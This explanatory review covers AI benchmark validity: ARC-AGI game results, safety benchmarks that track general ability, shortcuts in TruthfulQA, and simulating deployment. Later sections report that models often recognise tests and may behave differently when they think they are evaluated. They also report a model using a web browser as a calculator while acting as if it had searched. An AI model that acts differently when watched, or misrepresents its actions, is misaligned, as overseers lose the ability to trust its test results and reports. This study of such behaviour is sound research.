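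Some harnesses add much more than memory. Researchers at Duke University developed one while looking at three public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game, but stayed at 0% on another. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote each game's rules as a program, tested the program against what had happened in the game, and used it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% this way, but only on public games and with second attempts at those where it first scored below 80. ARC Prize does not use public games for official scores. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

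### What Astra did

Astra could not have replayed anyone's moves on the hidden games. According to ARC Prize, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before launch, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games the systems could finish. It now says frontier models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand the rules.

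Astra's notes give some idea of how it played. It invented a compact notation for each game, recording where objects were, what each control did and the order of its planned moves. Given a tool for running code, it wrote small programs for the maze game that found routes, predicted how the patrols would move and checked those predictions against what happened. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, considers this impressive, but says in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the key question is how robust the ability is.

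The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalization but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of the real world.

### Hidden gaps and fast recoveries

People draw opposite conclusions from the three versions. Some think each new version exposed a weakness in the models that earlier scores had hidden. The best models of early 2026 had improved rapidly on ARC-AGI-2 but scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3. If the earlier scores had measured a general ability to learn, these models should have done better on ARC-AGI-3's games.

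Others are more impressed by how scores recovered after each new version came out. It took about five years for a model to pass 75% on ARC-AGI-1. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to 95.8% in 18 months, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in less than six months. On this view, systems that master one new format after another must have some general ability.

Both arguments have weaknesses. The recoveries came from new models, whose developers had already seen the format. Chollet counts the developers' experience as well as the model's, so a fast recovery may show how quickly a company can train for a benchmark. In its analysis, ARC Prize doesn't say whether OpenAI had trained Astra on similar games.

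The gaps came partly from the test itself. Keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning nearly tripled its score on the public games to 38.3%, still below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average tester. ARC Prize also aims to make each version "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The tasks are not a random sample of new tasks, so a low first score proves that a weakness exists but doesn't show how common such weaknesses are.

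Scores on a new version of ARC-AGI would be better evidence if models were tested before anyone could train for it. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. If models finished before the release do well immediately, with their usual memory features on, practice on that format can't be the reason. If they fail, people who believe models have hidden gaps will have a third example, but it would be more convincing if models also failed tasks that weren't chosen for being hard for AI.

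*PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that solves one of the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles can apply the same rule to closely related problems. If a model solved a puzzle by learning to fill enclosed areas, for example, it should also be able to fill them in other grids.

Cost per task is of limited help in judging general ability. Astra's best run cost about $340 per hidden game, roughly 20 times what ARC Prize paid a person who finished one. A high cost suggests that a system is searching through many possibilities, an inefficiency that counting actions misses. But a low cost doesn't show general ability, since Vakde's network was extremely cheap and could only do ARC puzzles.

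Performance on new tasks unrelated to ARC is the closest measure of how well a model learns new tasks. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. This is encouraging, although the model could have read a great deal about the first Slay the Spire. *DiG-bench* (2026) offers other discovery games, played in text, which can show whether success depends on ARC's coloured grids.

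The mathematical proofs of 2026 are stronger evidence that AI systems can do things nobody has shown them how to do. But in mathematics, as in ARC's games, a program can check success exactly. Marcus expects AI systems to have more trouble with open-ended work. A month after it almost completed ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in fewer than a quarter of its runs on ExpertCrowd-SWE's software tasks. Those tasks are deliberately difficult, which exaggerates the contrast, but near-perfect play in an unfamiliar game clearly did not carry over to near-perfect work on unfamiliar software.

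## Safety benchmarks and the safety of models

A safety benchmark is meant to represent how a system will behave once people use it, including people who want to misuse it. This is harder to check than whether a system can finish a game or fix a bug, because many harms are rare or happen where the developer can't see them. Greater ability can also make a system safer in some ways and more dangerous in others. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of chemistry, where the knowledge that makes a model a good tutor could also help someone do harm.

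In a review of 210 safety benchmarks, 81% tested only for risks that their makers had defined in advance, and 68% stopped after a single exchange with the model. For 79%, the main or only result was a pass rate, which counts trivial and disastrous failures equally.

A pass rate also doesn't measure how often a situation arises. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests involving self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxic language. Yu and colleagues multiply each failure rate by the share of such requests in a public collection of real conversations. This gives about 1 self-harm failure per 100,000 requests of all kinds (0.022 × 0.0005) and about 7 failures involving hate or toxic language (0.049 × 0.0014). The second estimate is about six times the first before rounding, although the refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points.

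### Finding a general factor

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a higher safety score may only show that a model is more capable overall. To check this, researchers first need a measure of general ability. They usually get one from principal component analysis, which condenses many scores into one. They put every benchmark on the same scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives a value $z_{ij}$ for model $i$ on benchmark $j$. They then look for weights $w_j$, with squares that add up to 1, that make the total

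$$g_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}$$

vary as much as possible from model to model. This total is the model's general score.

Here are four imaginary models with scores on two ability tests and two safety tests:

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | General score | Truthfulness | Resisting flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | −2.08 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 70 | 0.06 | 50 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 65 | 0.32 | 45 | 60 |
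| D | 80 | 75 | 1.70 | 70 | 50 |

When there are only two ability tests and they are positively correlated, each always has a weight of $1/\sqrt{2}$ in the general score. Model A is 1.34 standard deviations below average in maths and 1.60 below in knowledge, so its general score is $-(1.34+1.60)/\sqrt{2}$, or −2.08. The two tests have a correlation of 0.84, and the general score accounts for 92% of the variation in them.

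The next step is to compare rankings. If $d$ is the difference between a model's rank on the general score and its rank on a safety test, the Spearman correlation for $n$ models is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

The truthfulness test ranks the models in the same order as the general score, except that B and C are swapped, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. On the flattery test, the more capable models mostly do worse, and the correlation is −0.8.

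### Safetywashing

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, did this with real models. They scored 27 base models, trained only to predict text, and 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks, including GSM8K, WinoGrande and MedQA. The general score captured 78% of the variation among the base models and 71% among the chat models. They then correlated the general score with scores on a range of safety benchmarks, reversed where necessary so that higher always meant safer. The table shows some of the results for chat models.

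| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common false beliefs | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions correctly | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that visitors prefer | 0.62 |
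| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Does little harm in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

QuALITY and GPQA are in the list because researchers use them to study how people could supervise models on tasks that people find difficult.

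For comparison, the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. By that standard, QuALITY, ETHICS, TruthfulQA and GPQA lack discriminant validity, because they are hard to distinguish from further tests of ability. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely track general ability. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting an ordinary gain in ability as a gain in safety. One of their examples is BBQ, a test of social bias. In half of its questions, the text gives the answer, so a model mainly has to read carefully. Scores on that half have a correlation of 0.77 with general ability. BBQ's makers intended that half as a comparison for the ambiguous questions, but Google DeepMind has reported it as a safety result.

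Some of these figures are uncertain. With 26 models, the 95% confidence interval for Chatbot Arena's 0.62 runs from about 0.3 to 0.8, and models from the same company are too similar to count as fully independent. But the difference between TruthfulQA and the jailbreak tests is far too large to be due to chance.

Even the choice of formula can turn a safety measure into an ability measure. A system is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure, which helps people decide when to rely on it. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. If a system always states confidence $c$ and is right with frequency $p$, its score for a simple right-or-wrong answer is

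$$(p-c)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. A system that assigns its answers 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. One that assigns 80% confidence and is right 95% of the time is worse calibrated but gets a better score, 0.07, because it makes fewer mistakes. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.955 between accuracy and calibration when they measured calibration with the Brier score, and 0.20 when they used a measure based on the first term alone.

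### Size and ability

The general score may partly measure size. Among Ren and colleagues' base models, its correlation with the computing power used in training was 0.965. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, Kearns (2025) tries to separate a model's size from its abilities, and both from measurement error, such as the effect of a confusing instruction. Kearns uses scores for 4,395 models on 19 kinds of puzzle from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard.

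In simplified form, the thesis assumes that

$$a_i = w \log n_i + \epsilon_i, \qquad b_i = L a_i + e_i .$$

A model has a few abilities $a_i$, which depend partly on its number of parameters $n_i$. Its scores $b_i$ depend on those abilities and on an error $e_i$ for each kind of puzzle. The matrix $L$ shows how much each kind of puzzle depends on each ability. Principal component analysis has no error term, so quirks of a particular test can affect its estimates of ability.

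When Kearns ran an ordinary factor analysis on the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the puzzles shared. The new method instead found three substantial abilities, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the single dominant factor reflected size, but the thesis's own results suggest that size explains only part of what the puzzles have in common, and not most of it. The new method uses information about size, but it also transforms the scores to allow for guessing and for the way they level off near the top. With that transformation and no information about size, it found almost the same three abilities (41%, 37% and 14%). Removing the effect of size from the scores also lowered the average correlation between puzzles only from 0.64 to 0.48.

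Kearns then tested how well the estimates predict new scores. For each kind of puzzle, Kearns estimated abilities from the other 18, used the weakest 80% of models to learn how those abilities relate to scores on the puzzle left out, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for size alone. The advantage over principal components isn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it comes from a single kind of puzzle. None of the puzzles tests safety, so it is still unknown whether the method would help separate safety from ability.

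### When ability makes a system safer

A safety benchmark can track ability and still measure something that matters. If a model makes fewer false claims about medicines because it knows more about medicine, its users are safer. Ren and colleagues accept this, but argue that such a property will probably improve anyway as companies build more capable models, so safety researchers should work on problems that greater capability won't solve. A company whose model scores well on TruthfulQA may therefore be right that the model is more truthful, but the score is poor evidence that the company has made a special effort on safety.

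A correlation across many models also doesn't show what happens when someone changes one model. A researcher can run TruthfulQA on the same model before and after applying a new safety method, which keeps general ability roughly constant. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, notes that a benchmark can be useful for detecting the effect of a meaningful change even if it is a poor measure of a broad ability. Ren and colleagues reply that people stop restricting a benchmark to such uses once it becomes popular. They also warn that a low correlation with ability doesn't make a benchmark good, since random scores would have no correlation with ability.

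Predictions that a property will improve with ability can also be wrong. When TruthfulQA came out in 2021, larger models gave more false answers, possibly because they were better at imitating the false beliefs in their training text. By 2024 the relationship had reversed, so a correlation measured on one generation of models may not hold for the next.

### TruthfulQA without the questions

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. *TruthfulQA* (2021) reports that the best model at the time answered 58% of them truthfully, while people answered 94% truthfully. Models wrote those answers in their own words, but many researchers later used a multiple-choice version because it is easier to grade.

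*Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), by Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja, showed that a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no rules, could score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA with the question hidden. Each item has one correct answer and four or five wrong ones, so guessing would score about 17% to 20%. Like the partial-input tests on inference data, this result shows that a shortcut exists but doesn't establish that models rely on it.

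*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025), co-written by two of the benchmark's creators, explains the flaw. The creators had written many answers as rewordings of one another to help with grading free-form responses, so several wrong options in a multiple-choice item may make the same claim. If three options say in different words that something will give you a cold, and a fourth says that nothing will happen, you can guess that the fourth is correct without seeing the question.

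The original scoring partly avoided this problem because it measured the probability a model assigned to each answer separately. People later began showing models all the options at once, which lets a model pick the odd one out. Evans and colleagues responded with a new version that has only two options per question, so neither is the odd one out.

Other clues don't depend on the number of options. *Judging by the cover* reports that 25% of TruthfulQA's true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. A rule that picks whichever of two answers opens with a negation, and guesses when both or neither do, would be right about 60% of the time if the openings of the two answers are independent. That is well below 79.6%, but a model could combine this clue with others, such as that true answers tend to be longer and more cautious.

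### Several behaviours in one score

Many safety benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined four such tests in HELM Safety, a public ranking of models. Three were saturated, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%. The average for the fourth, HarmBench, was 67%.

Stewart and colleagues then checked whether HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse. They took the results of 81 AI models on 398 items, hid a fifth of the results, and fitted statistical models of the kind exam boards use to the rest. They then tested how well each statistical model predicted the hidden results. The best one with a single underlying trait had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322. The error fell to 0.258 with separate traits for direct requests, requests set in a longer text, and requests for copyrighted text.

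The copyright items stood out most. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training. A model that has memorised little can do well on these items without being any more likely to refuse a dangerous request. Two models with the same HarmBench score may therefore pose quite different risks. Two language models assigned the scores, and the pattern could change with HarmBench's original grader.

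### Models that recognise tests

These scores are evidence that a model is safe in use only if it behaves in use as it does in the test. That assumption is less reliable for models that can recognise a test.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. The chance that a model rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. The records of ordinary use came from public sources and may differ from the conversations that a company sees. Li and colleagues also found that how test-like a record looked depended partly on which model wrote it, so a careless choice of records can change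 the ranking.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The groups included safety tests, SWE-bench and a mathematics competition. The model seemed to rely mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions.

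In both studies, researchers asked the model directly whether it was being tested. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or may not act on it. Williams and colleagues therefore also looked at the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote during its tasks. In one set of safety tests, the model wrote that it was being evaluated in 27% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

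There is also evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI states that test awareness has already influenced the results of some evaluations. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which changing a model's internal signals of test awareness shifted its safety-related behaviour. A model might behave better because it is being watched, or worse because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. A safety score can therefore be too high or too low, and the score alone doesn't show which.

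### Test results and behaviour in use

Williams and colleagues also compared test results with what happened after release. OpenAI's usual safety tests include difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The researchers looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of prohibited content in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Results on the difficult prompts moved in the same direction as the real rate in seven of the 13 cases, about as often as would be expected by chance.

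Thirteen cases are too few to conclude that the prompts are useless for this purpose. The prompts are also mainly meant to show how a model copes with rare situations. But the result gives little reason to think that a better score on such a test means users will see less misbehaviour.

The researchers instead simulate the release. They take a sample of recent conversations with the old model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model counts the replies that contain misbehavior. This method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the same 13 cases. It also gave the new model few signs that it was in a test. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the figure for real ones.

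The method is less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it was no better on average than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. Its largest error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors seem to come from differences between the simulated setting and the real one, which OpenAI may be able to reduce. The same kind of automatic grader judged both the simulated and the real replies, so the comparison can't reveal misbehaviour that the grader misses.

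Outside researchers can't see a company's private conversations, but they can use public ones. In 64% of comparisons, the simulation correctly predicted which of two OpenAI models would misbehave more, using a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024.

Simulation is also a poor way to find very rare failures. If a disastrous reply occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including one. So developers still need tests that provoke such failures, even though those tests can't show how often they will happen in use.
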